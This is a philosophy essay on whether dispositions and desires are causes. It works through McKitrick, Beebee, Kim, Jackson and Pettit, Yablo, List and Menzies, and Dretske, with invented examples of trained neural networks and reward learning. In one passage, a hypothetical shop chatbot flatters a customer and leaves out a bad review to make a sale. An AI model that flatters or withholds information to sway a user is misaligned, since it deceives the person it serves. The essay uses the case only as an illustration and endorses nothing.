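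The lawfulness test gives different results for different dispositions. A property passes if a law of nature connects it with the effect. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim doubted that dispositions could pass, because their bases are so varied. McKitrick replies with an example close to Molière's. Opiates differ in chemical structure, but they all bind to the same kind of receptor in the brain, and it makes sense to group them by their power to relieve pain. Provocativeness is less likely to pass, because an animal might attack in response to a color, a smell or a way of moving, and it is hard to believe that one law covers all three.

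Dispositions fail the exclusion test because, as Prior and colleagues argued, their bases are already sufficient for the effect. But many ordinary properties would fail it too. Suppose a crimson cape enrages a bull. The cape is also red, and it reflects light in some exact way. If its being crimson enraged the bull, the test makes its redness irrelevant, and if its exact reflectance did, its being crimson is irrelevant too. McKitrick sees no reason to expect one of these sets of properties to be privileged.

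The independence test, as stated in McKitrick's later chapter *Causal Relevance*, requires the property to be independent of its effect "in some sense". A strict version would exclude any property connected to its effect by meaning or necessity. Dispositions fail this version, but so does "the cause of the fire", which is a good reason to reject the strict version. A milder version might require only that the property can be present without the effect. Dormitivity would pass, because opium in a locked drawer is dormitive even if nobody ever takes it.

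McKitrick finds minimal sufficiency the most promising of these ideas. A set of properties is minimally sufficient if, given the laws of nature, it is enough for the effect and no smaller part of it is. Fragility belongs to such a set, together with the blow and the background conditions. The molecular bonds may belong to another, since the definition allows more than one. But some irrelevant properties also pass. A refrigerator might hum and also have the property that, if it hums, it cools. Together these are enough to keep the food cold, and neither is enough alone, so the humming counts as a cause of the cold. McKitrick suggests admitting only natural properties, meaning those that reflect real similarities between things. That would bring back the question of which dispositions resemble the power of opiates and which resemble provocativeness.

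The six tests therefore weaken the thesis that dispositions are causally impotent more than they support the view that dispositions are causes. The tests that dispositions fail also exclude properties that seem clearly relevant, while the tests they pass also admit properties that seem irrelevant, such as the whiteness of a ball and the humming of a refrigerator. McKitrick says the dispute is partly about what causal efficacy is.

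### The cat on the keyboard

In *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, Beebee (2017) thinks a proper account of causal relevance will exclude dispositions. She accepts that counterfactual dependence usually indicates relevance. If John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty way, the jauntiness is relevant to her surprise but not to her reply, since she would have replied anyway. But some dependence is spurious. When Jagbir smiles and Jake smiles back, Jagbir also has the property of smiling or climbing Everest. Jake would not have smiled if she had lacked that property, but the property played no part in his smiling.

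Beebee thinks that dispositions produce the same kind of spurious dependence, because it is so easy for a thing to have one. The pillowcases on her washing line have a disposition to move exactly as they are moving when they hang exactly as they do in exactly this wind. Counting that disposition as an influence on their movement, in addition to the fabric and the wind, would be counting the same thing twice. She also defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that typically makes letters appear on her screen and that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause. Her cat, Fang, is a letter-maker while he stands on the "k" key seeking her affection. No "k" would have appeared if he had not been a letter-maker, but his paw on the key made it appear, rather than his being a letter-maker.

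Pointing to antidotes doesn't answer this argument. Beebee agrees that pain typically but not always leads to wincing, since she can sometimes have a blood test without wincing much, and that this weakens the complaint about necessary connections. But her own complaint doesn't rely on necessity, because Fang could have been a letter-maker and produced no letter. She also distinguishes it from the exclusion argument, which she thinks has good answers.

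Beebee's examples are convincing partly because she made up the dispositions to fit the effects. From "It moved like that because it was disposed to move like that", we learn nothing about pillowcases that we hadn't just seen. Being a hallucinogen, which she puts in the same class, is less like this, because we can use it to predict what will happen to the next person who takes the drug. Beebee could reply that this makes a property useful without making it a cause. She says that mental properties can be useful and have a place in explanations even if they are not causally relevant, and that mental events, such as a particular pain, can still be causes. So even if she is right about properties, a desire explanation could be a good one, depending on what we learn from it.

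### What a desire explanation can tell us

Even the candidate doctor's answer can be informative. A patient who takes a pill and sleeps well may have slept because she was exhausted, or because she trusted the pill. Someone who says the pill worked because it is sleep-inducing rules out both explanations, and implies that it would also work on a rested person who drank it in cocoa without knowing. Kistler makes a similar point about glass. A glass that isn't fragile might break if it falls on a land mine, so when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we place the main cause in the glass and not in its surroundings. We also say something about how it broke, since an explosive glass would have broken differently.

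Now suppose a clothing shop's chatbot tells a customer that the coat he is looking at is an excellent choice. The explanation "It flattered him because it is disposed to flatter" has just as little content. It implies that the praise didn't depend on anything special about this conversation, such as the customer asking for a compliment. But anyone who has watched the chatbot with a few other customers already knows this, and the explanation predicts only more flattery.

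"It praised the coat because it wanted to make the sale" is a much bolder explanation. A chatbot that wants the sale, and believes that praise will help, should also do other things it believes will help, such as mentioning a discount or leaving out a bad review. It should stop praising a coat that is out of stock. If the customer says that compliments make him suspicious, a chatbot that is merely disposed to flatter will probably keep complimenting him. One that wants the sale and believes him should talk about the coat's lining instead. The shop could check these predictions in an afternoon, and the explanation could easily turn out to be false.

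Unlike a dormitive virtue, a desire produces particular actions only together with beliefs. On the dispositional theory, wanting a sale means being disposed to do what one believes will lead to a sale, which includes nothing about coats or praise. So "it did what it thought would make the sale because it wanted the sale" is almost as empty as explaining sleep by a dormitive virtue. "It praised the coat because it wanted the sale" is not empty, even though it may explain the same action. McKitrick's point about descriptions applies here too. The connection in meaning depends on how we describe the action, so it can't show that the desire had no part in causing it.

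The explanation also doesn't require a separate part of the chatbot that represents the sale. Owens (2014) argues that when we ascribe a disposition or a mental state, we don't pick out an internal state with its own causal role, but we can still be giving a causal explanation. Block and Beebee would disagree about the word "causal", though both could accept the predictions about the out-of-stock coat and the suspicious customer.

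Appealing to beliefs can also make the desire explanation too flexible. If the chatbot keeps paying compliments after the customer has objected, a defender of the explanation can say that it didn't believe him. With enough such adjustments, the explanation would fit anything the chatbot did, making it worse than the dormitive virtue, which at least predicts sleep. We therefore need evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the behavior in dispute. For example, the shop could have the chatbot write a note about the customer for a human sales assistant. If the chatbot writes that he dislikes compliments but keeps complimenting him, it probably didn't want the sale.

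## The cracked flask and the pecking pigeon: when the more general property is the better explanation

Suppose the shop finds that its chatbot did want to sell the coat. Someone could still conclude that the chatbot's weights and the customer's message fully caused its behavior, and that the want was present but had no effect. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made an influential argument of this kind about human minds.

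### Kim's exclusion argument

The problem of mental causation was originally how an immaterial soul could move a body, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Causation* (2003). Few philosophers now believe in souls, and many think that Nora's coming to want tea is an event in her brain. Events in her brain can certainly move her arm, but this one might do so only because of its electrical and chemical properties, and not because it is a case of wanting tea. Raymont's *An Idle Threat* (1999) traces this doubt to C. D. Broad in 1925 and George Santayana in 1906. If only the physical properties cause her arm to move, Nora may do what she wants, but she "cannot act because of what she wants", as Raymont writes of an older theory.

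Kim aimed his argument at non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical with them. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), give a simplified version of it. Applied to Nora, it goes like this:

1. Nora's want depends on her brain, in the sense that what she wants could not have been different without some physical difference. Philosophers say that the want "supervenes" on her physical properties.
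2. The want is not identical with the state her brain is in, because other brain states could have realized the same want.
3. Physical effects have sufficient physical causes, so some state of her brain was sufficient for her reaching for the kettle.
4. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So Nora's want did not cause her to reach for the kettle.

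Kim thought this conclusion showed that non-reductive physicalism was untenable.

The fourth step is the exclusion principle. Kim allowed an exception for cases like a firing squad, in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. List and Menzies doubt that wants and brain states are like this. We can ask whether the victim would have died if only one soldier had fired, but we can't ask what Nora would have done if she had been in that brain state without the want, since being in that state guarantees that she has the want.

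The argument resembles the 1982 argument about fragility, but it doesn't require desires to be dispositions. Even someone who thinks that wanting tea is a matter of pleasure or reward has to answer it if they accept that different brains can realize the same desire.

### What the boiling water explains

In "Program Explanation" (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered arguments like Kim's by distinguishing explaining an effect from producing it. In their example, someone heats water in a closed glass flask until it boils, and the flask cracks. The flask cracked because the water was boiling, but one particular molecule produced the crack by hitting the glass with enough momentum to break a bond.

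Jackson and Pettit concluded that the boiling did not produce the crack. The boiling did not set that molecule moving, because the water's boiling partly consists in its molecules' moving like that. Nor did the boiling hit the glass alongside the molecule. But it did make it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough to crack it, and if this one had missed, another would have cracked it a moment later.

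They called this a program explanation. When a computer runs a program, only electrical processes produce the result, but the program ensures that processes that produce it will occur. In the same way, a property "programs for" an effect if its presence ensures, or makes very probable, the presence of some property that produces the effect. On this view, Nora's desire programs for her reaching for the kettle. Anyone with her desire and beliefs is in some state that will move an arm toward a kettle, and in Nora's case it is a particular state of her brain.

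The program explanation, that the flask cracked because the water was boiling, also contains information that the story about the molecule leaves out. Someone who knows only which molecule broke which bond doesn't know whether a second flask on the same burner is in danger, or that turning the burner down could protect it.

Jackson had also co-written the 1982 paper on the impotence of dispositions, and he still held that view. In a program explanation, desires explain actions but are causally inert. Kim thought this conceded the main point, because in his view a property that programs for an effect carries information about the real causes but is not one of them.

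Even if desires are not themselves efficacious, people can still do much of what they do with desire explanations. Nora's boyfriend can still predict that she will look for another teapot if the usual one is dirty, and he can still keep her away from the kettle by talking her out of wanting tea. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it seems to survive too. A man who goes to the gym to see his friends, and who also wants to lose weight, has two desires that fit what he does. If the brain state underlying his desire for company produced the trip, and the state underlying his desire to lose weight played no part in it, then his desire for company explains the trip, even if neither desire is efficacious.

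It is also hard to be very troubled if desires are inert in the same way as boiling water. If the boiling is inert because the molecules produce the effect, then so is almost everything that biologists, engineers and economists cite as a cause. Desires are therefore not second-rate compared with ordinary causes.

A more serious difficulty is that properties can share a basis. Suppose someone touches an aluminum ladder to a power line and gets a shock. The free electrons in the metal carry the current, and they also make the ladder opaque. In this ladder, opacity goes along with what produced the shock, yet nobody would say that the shock happened because the ladder was opaque. Jackson and Pettit could answer that opacity doesn't ensure that there are free electrons, since a dry wooden ladder is opaque too and would have been much safer. This is a good answer, but it relies on comparing the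 ladder with other ladders, not on finding what produced the shock in this one. The same kind of comparison can support the bolder claim that the more general property is itself a cause.

### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo made the bolder claim in "Mental Causation" (1992). A trainer has taught a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. Did she peck because the chip was red or because it was scarlet?

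Kim's exclusion principle seems to imply that the chip's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck and its being red did not, since being scarlet was sufficient for the pecking and the chip's redness supervenes on its exact shade. That is absurd for a pigeon trained to respond to red. Yablo thought "red" was the better answer to why she pecked, because "scarlet" is too specific and might suggest that she would have ignored a crimson chip.

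Yablo called this requirement proportionality. A cause should be specific enough to bring about its effect but should not include details that make no difference to it. As Woodward notes in *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo defended both a weaker claim, that it is better to cite the red color than the scarlet, and a stronger one, that the red color caused the pecking and the scarlet color did not. The weaker claim is hard to deny, but only the stronger one would reverse Kim's argument, by ruling out the more specific property as a cause instead of the more general one.

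In Yablo's test, one property "screens off" another from an effect if something with the first property but not the second would still produce the effect. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would still peck at a chip that was red but not scarlet. Being colored does not screen off red, because she would ignore a chip that was colored but not red. So red is proportional to the pecking, while scarlet is too narrow and being colored is too broad.

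Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, meaning that to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way. Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, separates two parts of Yablo's reasoning. The first is that determinates do not prevent their determinables from having a causal influence. The second, which Yablo needed to extend the argument from pigeons to minds, is that mental properties are related to neural ones as determinables are to determinates, or in a very similar way.

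That premise is doubtful if desires are dispositions. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that, on dispositional theories, mental properties are not related to physical properties as red is to scarlet.

A craving for tea and a mild inclination toward it are both specific ways of wanting tea, but a pattern of firing in Nora's brain doesn't seem to be one in the same sense. List and Menzies add that nothing could be scarlet without being red, whereas physicalists don't usually claim that it is logically impossible for a brain like Nora's to exist without her mind. They therefore keep Yablo's idea about causes and drop the comparison with shades of color.

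### Changing one thing to see what else changes

According to James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if some change to X from outside would change Y, provided that the change affects Y only through X.

Raymont quotes a 1912 story by Hugh Elliot that shows why this is useful. Someone behind a screen is hammering on an anvil, and a light throws the shadows of the hammer and anvil onto a wall. People who can see only the wall conclude that one shadow makes the sound by striking the other. Elliot thought that states of consciousness were like these shadows. To apply Woodward's test, the audience would switch off the light. The shadows would vanish but the hammering would go on, so the shadows don't cause the sound.

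Desires do better than shadows on this test. If Nora's boyfriend talks her out of wanting tea, she leaves the kettle alone. He also changes her brain, but that is no objection, because nobody could change what she wants and leave her brain exactly as it was. If the test required changing the desire and nothing else, every property that depends on another would fail it, including the boiling of water. We do need to rule out changes that affect her behavior by a separate route, as when he talks for so long that she has to leave for work.

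List and Menzies use a similar idea to say exactly when one property, F, makes a difference to another, G. Two conditionals have to be true:

- If F is present, G is present.
- If F is absent, G is absent.

Both have to hold across all relevantly similar possible situations. For Sophie, these might be situations in which she has had the same training and sees the chips in the same setting. If the chip is red, she pecks, and if it isn't red, she doesn't, so its being red makes a difference. Its being scarlet doesn't, because the most similar chips that aren't scarlet are other shades of red, and she would peck at those too.

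Their example of a drug shows how the two conditionals work together. The possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams. Any dose of 150 or more cures the patient, and any lower dose does nothing. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "He took more than 50 milligrams" is too broad to be what made the difference, because similar patients take 100 and stay ill. "He took exactly 150 milligrams" is too narrow, because he would also have recovered on 200. "He took at least 150 milligrams" satisfies both conditionals.

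This works only if the relevant situations include some besides the actual one. The patient took more than 50 milligrams and recovered. On David Lewis's standard theory of conditionals, those two facts alone make it true that if he takes more than 50 milligrams, he recovers. List and Menzies depart from Lewis by requiring the conditional to hold for other patients like him too.

Their neuroscience example comes from Woodward. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A firing rate is an average, so many different sequences of firing can have the same rate, and any of them can realize a monkey's intention to reach for a particular piece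 of fruit.

Suppose a monkey with this intention reaches for the fruit. The exact sequence of firing was sufficient for the reach. But if that sequence had not occurred, another that realized the same intention would probably have occurred instead, and the monkey would still have reached. Without the intention, it would not have reached. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and that the exact sequence of firing did not.

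### A hundred networks with one goal

Here is an invented example, numbers included, of how this would apply to neural networks. A developer trains 100 networks to steer a simulated robot toward a red ball. Each network starts from different random weights, and no two end up with the same ones. In early tests they all act as if they want to reach the ball. They follow it when someone moves it, go around blocked doors and ignore a blue ball. The developer then tests each network in 100 new houses. Together they reach the ball in 9,800 of the 10,000 trials, or 98%.

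Next, she copies the networks and trains the goal away. The copies still steer the robot through doors and around furniture, but they no longer pursue the ball. In the same houses, the robot reaches the ball in 400 trials, or 4%, mostly by wandering into it.

Network 37 is typical and reaches the ball in 98 of its 100 trials, including one set in a kitchen. Did its goal or its exact weights make the difference in that trial?

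List and Menzies state their conditionals for cases without chance, but say that the account can easily be extended to probabilities. A network with the goal reaches the ball 98% of the time, and a network without it 4%, a difference of 94 percentage points. A network with the exact weights of network 37 also reaches the ball 98% of the time, but so do the other 99 original networks, which lack those weights. Among networks with the goal, then, having exactly these weights makes no difference to how often they reach the ball.

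If we count the retrained copies among the networks that lack these weights, there are 199 such networks, and their average success is (99 × 98% + 100 × 4%) ÷ 199, or about 51%. The exact weights then seem to make a difference of 47 points, but only because about half of the networks in the comparison have lost the goal.

Before she credited the goal, the developer would have to check whether retraining had damaged something else, such as the ability to recognize a doorway. Researchers who alter real language models face the same worry. She could test for such damage by training the copies to pursue the blue ball. If they reached the blue ball 98% of the time and the red one 4%, their abilities would be intact. She would also need the early tests to identify which networks had the goal. If she counted a network as having the goal only because it reached the ball in these houses, she would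 have built its high success rate into her definition.

Someone who thinks the weights are the better explanation could still object to the choice of comparison. If someone had trained network 37's goal away, its weights would have been different and it would probably have failed. List and Menzies admit that it depends on the context which situations count as similar. But they think people who explain behavior psychologically usually expect the explanation to remain true after small changes in how the brain realizes the mental state. This expectation is reasonable for networks too. It would be very surprising if the robot stopped finding the ball because the developer changed one of network 37's weights in the eighth decimal place.

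### When the exact weights make the difference

Now suppose the developer puts the ball behind a locked door. The lock reads the file containing the network's weights and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if anything in the file changes. The lock opens only for the checksum of network 37.

Network 37 still reaches the ball in 98 of 100 trials. The other 99 networks have the goal just as strongly but never get past the door, so only 98 of the 10,000 trials succeed, just under 1%. So it no longer holds that if a network has the goal, it reaches the ball. A network with exactly these weights nearly always reaches it, and a network with any other weights does not. The exact weights, rather than the goal, now make the difference. List and Menzies describe a similar reversal of the verdict about Sophie. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson things, the target's being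 crimson, rather than its being red, makes the difference to its pecking.

If we consider only network 37, and assume that its weights stay as they are unless someone changes them, both its goal and its exact weights satisfy the two conditionals. The network gets through the door with its goal, and would not if someone trained the goal away. The same is true of its exact weights. List and Menzies prove that this can happen, but only if the effect would disappear when the higher-level property remained and its realization changed slightly. They infer that even a version of the exclusion principle restricted to difference-makers is true of some systems and false of others, so nobody can establish it just by thinking about what "cause" means. Jäger disputes this in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*. He raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier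 work, which puts in question whether the restricted principle is false at all.

People are often reluctant to speak of causes when the dependence is this delicate. In Lewis's example, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have been hired moves to a distant city, marries someone there and has children and grandchildren. If Lewis had not written the letter, these descendants would never have lived, and so never have died. Yet it sounds wrong to say that his letter caused their deaths. Woodward thinks this is because the connection would have failed if almost anything had gone a little differently, for instance if the candidate had left a party earlier.

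Many questions about behavior fall between the cases of the open house and the locked door. Suppose network 37 could have reached the kitchen equally quickly through either of two doors and took the left one. Its goal explains why it went to the kitchen but not why it went left. Its exact weights probably don't explain that well either, since many networks with other weights would also have gone left. The best answer might be that training gave it a slight bias toward the left, which is more specific than its goal but much less specific than its full list of weights.

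### Whether this is about causes or only about explanations

A natural objection is that proportionality is a good rule for choosing explanations but a bad one for identifying causes. The chip that Sophie pecked was scarlet, and it seems strange to deny that its scarlet color affected her. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* examines two attempts to answer Kim with a theory of causation and finds that both require causes to be proportional to their effects. The paper treats this requirement as a defect and concludes that nobody should rely on proportionality to save mental causes from exclusion.

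A strict requirement would exclude many desires as causes. Suppose Nora wants a cup of Darjeeling and puts the kettle on. She would also have put it on if she had wanted Assam or instant soup. So she would still have put it on without the desire for Darjeeling, at least if the most similar situations are ones in which she wants some other hot drink. The standard that rules out the exact state of her brain as the cause therefore also rules out her desire for Darjeeling, and leaves only something like a desire for a hot drink. But a theory meant to defend ordinary desire explanations shouldn't imply that it's false to say she put the kettle on because she wanted Darjeeling.

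Yablo's weaker claim avoids the problem. "She wanted Darjeeling" can be true and name a cause, even though "she wanted a hot drink" would better explain why she put the kettle on. Woodward seems closer to this position. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he connects proportionality with how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to the effect. This is a matter of degree, and a claim can leave something out without being false.

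The weaker claim also requires less of desires, because it allows the weights to be causes too. Kim's argument works only if the weights or the neurons exclude the want as a cause. If both can be causes, and the want is often the more informative one to mention, the argument fails, and we don't have to show that the weights did nothing. Raymont goes further and argues that a property's causal relevance is nothing more than a kind of explanatory relevance. If he is right, anyone who grants that desires explain actions has no further question to raise about whether desires are causally relevant.

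Another difficulty is that the weights can take many values, so comparing "these exact weights" with "any other weights" is crude. A complete table of every possible setting of the weights, showing how often a network with each setting would reach the ball, would contain everything the developer learned about the goal and much more. Woodward's later view is that proportionality permits explanations in general terms but does not require them, and that in practice nobody ever knows the exact physical details that a maximally detailed explanation would need. The second point is obviously true of brains but only half true of networks, since the developer has every weight in a file but does not have the table. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights would have 2 to the power of 1,000 possible settings, a number with 302 digits. Nobody could write that table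 down, but describing the network's goal summarizes it in a usable form.

Beebee favors Woodward's answer to Kim over the others available, but she thinks it deals only with the worry that a want has too many possible bases. It doesn't answer her own complaint about dispositions, since her cat's being a letter-maker can satisfy conditionals of this kind too. The developer's early tests help a little, because with them it is a discovery that networks that go around blocked doors in one house also find the ball in another. But Beebee could still deny that what the networks share is a further cause.

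Kim replied that his opponents were discussing something else. By causation he meant "generation, or effective production and determination", which he considered stronger than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies answer that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose conception he adopted, explains what production is. If it only means that one thing is sufficient for another, it isn't causation. Taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for a man not to become pregnant, but the pills aren't the cause.

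This answer is a little quick, because Kim could reply that production requires a physical process running from cause to effect, like the one from the molecule to the crack in the flask, and that no such process connects the pills with the man's failure to become pregnant. But this sense of production doesn't support the claim that the weights moved the robot and the goal did not, since the weights themselves have a basis in the hardware. If only physical processes produce anything, the charges and currents in the computer moved the robot, and the weights didn't move it any more than the goal did.

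## The thermostat and the trained rat: what triggers behavior and what set the system up

The arguments about fragility and Kim's exclusion argument both treat a disposition or desire as competing with its physical basis to explain the same event, such as the glass breaking or the arm moving. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a desire and its physical basis explain different things. On his account, events in Nora's nervous system explain why her arm moves when it does, while her beliefs and desires explain why those events cause that movement and not another. If he was right, her desire could still explain something even if neural events alone caused her arm to move.

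### A thermostat wired to a garage door

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the idea with a thermostat wired to a garage door. A man is visiting a friend as the day gets warmer, and the friend's garage door opens. The warmth has bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This explains why the door opened just then, but not why the thermostat controls a door when most control a furnace or an air conditioner. To explain that, the visitor has to find out why his friend wired it that way. Maybe opening the garage cools the house or lets the dog out on hot days, or maybe the friend thought it was funny.

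Dretske called the warmth the triggering cause of the opening, and whatever led to the wiring its structuring cause. The wiring itself is a lasting condition, like the molecular bonds of a glass, and is distinct from both causes. The structuring cause put it there. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that a structuring cause is also an ordinary triggering cause of something else. When the friend joined the wires, this triggered the connection between the thermostat and the door. It is a structuring cause only in relation to the later openings, because it created a condition that the warmth needs to open the door.

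To apply this to people and animals, Dretske needed a view of what behavior is. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but she hasn't moved it. Dretske concluded that behavior is the process in which a state inside the animal, C, causes a movement, M, rather than the movement itself. Ludwig thinks this fits the way we ask for explanations. When we ask "Why did your arm go up?", we are asking about a movement, and a neurologist might answer. When we ask "Why did you raise your arm?", we seem to be asking about a process that ends in the movement, and the usual answer is a reason.

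### How the rat comes to press the lever

Dretske's main example is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever brings food, but only while the light is on. Whenever the light comes on, the rat's visual system enters some state, C, but at first C doesn't lead to any particular movement. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. After this has happened enough times, C causes the rat to press the lever.

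According to Dretske, C came to control the lever, rather than some other state of the rat, because C indicates the light. In his strict sense, one thing indicates another if, under certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. For example, an unusually wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. The rat presumably also has a state that indicates footsteps in the corridor, but the food didn't depend on footsteps, so that state never gained control of the lever.

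A tree ring indicates a tree's age but can't be mistaken about it, so indicating something isn't enough for believing it. But once C controls lever pressing because it indicates the light, C has the function of indicating the light, and it can fail to perform that function. If a knock on the head later puts the rat into C in the dark, C misrepresents the situation, and the rat has something like a false belief that the light is on.

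The rat's desire explains why the food affected its behavior. Dretske identified a pure desire for a reward, R, with the tendency of states like C to become linked to movements like M when M yields R. A rat without this tendency for food might press the lever just as often on the first day, but the pellets would not change what it did on the second. This account is close to the reward theories of desire, but it is also an unusual dispositional theory.

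Dretske's definition is unusual in what it counts as the manifestation of a desire. On Stalnaker's definition, the manifestation of the rat's desire for food is the pressing. On Dretske's, the stimulus is the arrival of food, and the manifestation is a new link in the rat that makes it press when the light comes on. The rat's desire is therefore related to today's press roughly as the friend's wish for a cooler house is related to today's opening of the garage door.

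### Sea slugs and butterflies

Dretske's account makes assumptions about nervous systems that could have been false. There might have been no identifiable C's or M's, or learning might have connected them regardless of what the C's indicate. Lockery and Stich compared the account with what neurobiologists knew in 1989. The C's were easy to find, since researchers had long known of neurons that respond to particular touches or sights. There were also plausible M's, because stimulating certain parts of the brain and spinal cord produces twitches, scratches and blinks.

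Neurobiologists knew little at the time about how rewards for pressing a lever change a rat. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which a reward or punishment follows a signal regardless of what the animal does, as meat powder followed a bell in Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Lockery and Stich argued that the same structuring question arises in classical conditioning, because an animal has many inner states that could come to control the movement, and only one of them does.

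The best-understood case was the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in its gill. More than 20 sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill, and each responds to touch in one region. Researchers activated one sensory neuron and shocked the slug's tail at about the same time. Afterward, that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal of the gill, but a sensory neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. The change took place at the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

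This fits Dretske's account well. Training strengthened a connection the slug already had, whereas the friend in the garage door example had to run a new wire. Lockery and Stich think this difference doesn't matter. Dretske needs only that what a neuron indicates explains why its connection, and not its neighbor's, grew stronger.

They thought the account worked much less well as a model of human belief. Their example is a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul because they feed on milkweed. The bird also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. Its inner state could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or anything that looks like a monarch. Only the foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, so Dretske's account favors the first reading. But by the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light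 is on, its inner state represents only the flashes that came with food, and it is hard to see why the rat keeps pressing during the others. If an inner state instead represents everything that triggers it, the bird can never be wrong about butterflies. People's beliefs are more exact than this. For example, Fred can believe that there is a beer in the fridge without believing that there is a beer or a stout in the fridge.

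The same difficulty affects desire. The rat's training doesn't settle whether it wants food, a certain taste, or an end to its hunger, because the pellets provided all three. Still, Lockery and Stich agree with Dretske that describing the circuitry doesn't fully explain the behavior. A complete description of the neurons of two twin rats would not explain why one presses when the light comes on and the other doesn't, because we would also need to know what had happened to them.

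### Two rewarded presses

A very small network shows how a history of reward can do this. It has one light detector, whose value x is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and one weight, w, from the detector to the lever. The probability p that the network presses the lever is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)).

Here e is about 2.718. The larger w is, the more likely the network is to press when the light is on. After each press, the following rule changes the weight:

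new w = old w + step size × reward × (1 − p) × x.

Let the step size be 1, and the reward be 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. When the network doesn't press, it gets no reward and w stays the same. The factor 1 − p makes the change smaller when the press was already likely. Engineers train real networks with more elaborate rules of the same type.

The weight starts at 0 and the light is on, so p = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Suppose the network presses and gets food. The new weight is 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, which raises p to 0.62. If it presses and gets food again, the weight becomes 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88, and p rises to 0.71.

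With the light off, x is 0, so the last factor in the rule is 0 and w cannot change. The network presses half the time in the dark, as it did at the start.

When the light comes on, the trained network presses. The light triggered that press, but an untrained copy shown the same light presses with a probability of only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the trained network. The two rewarded presses account for the difference, because they raised w from 0 to 0.88. Anyone who knows that w is 0.88 can calculate how likely the network is to press without knowing that it was ever rewarded, but the training explains why w has that value.

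This kind of claim is easier to check for networks than for rats. A developer can retrain the network from the same initial weight without the reward, in which case w stays at 0. She can also reward it for pulling a cord instead of pressing the lever, and see whether the light then leads it to pull the cord.

On Dretske's account, the pure desire for food is in the rule, together with whatever makes food count as a reward of 1, and not in the weight. Once developers stop changing a network's weights, it has no tendency to form new links. Taken literally, the account implies that a finished network has no pure desires left, only habits that an earlier desire produced. This is surprising, because a man who could no longer form new habits after an injury would still seem to want food.

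### A person who is five minutes old

Ludwig objects that explanations by reasons are not about the past. If you were convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, fully grown, you could still explain what he did by what he wanted. The point is even clearer if you imagine discovering this about yourself. If you opened the window because you wanted fresh air, learning that you had no childhood wouldn't change that. Yet on Dretske's view, such a person's reasons explain nothing, because he has no history of reward.

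Some philosophers would reply that a person without a past has no thoughts, because thoughts are about things only through a history of contact with them. Ludwig answers that the person in the example can have such a history, as long as he didn't acquire his dispositions through the kind of learning Dretske describes. If a history of five minutes is too short, we can make it 30 years. Ludwig also counts the ease with which we imagine the case as some evidence against Dretske.

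Ease of imagining is not very strong evidence, as Kripke's warning about heat showed. But how we use desire explanations also supports Ludwig. If Nora had come into existence five minutes ago, her boyfriend could still predict her behavior from her desire for tea, and change it by changing the desire. Her lack of a past would seem to take away only an explanation of how she came to like tea.

A defender of Dretske might count Nora's present wiring as the structuring cause. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives this some support. In its example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the structuring causes are "hardware and programming conditions", which a computer that came into existence five minutes ago would have. But this gives up the theory's advantage, because Nora's present wiring is the physical basis of her desire,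 and the original worry was that this basis leaves nothing for the desire to cause.

### One belief and many actions

A different objection starts from the fact that the same belief can lead to different actions. Suppose Ludwig believes that you have insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing. If he has a temper, he may insult you back, hit you, or plot your downfall. Next week he might react differently to the same belief. Dretske's account explains why an inner state causes the movement that training linked it to, but it doesn't seem to explain why the same state causes other movements that were never part of the training. Desires are just as flexible, since Nora's desire for tea can lead her to a kettle, a café or her neighbor's door.

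Ludwig considers the obvious reply that training gives C a role rather than a single movement, so that C could cause different things in combination with different states. He finds this puzzling. Strengthening a link whenever food arrives is a clear process, but he doubts that any such process could make a state combine with others in ways that suit what it is about.

In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert gives part of an answer. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges at a certain angle. They help a person see a table, and the person may then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep intruders out. The cells contribute to both actions because they track edges. Rupert also counts backpropagation among the learning processes that can give inner states such roles. In backpropagation, a program works backward from an error in a network's output and adjusts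 each connection according to how much it contributed to the error.

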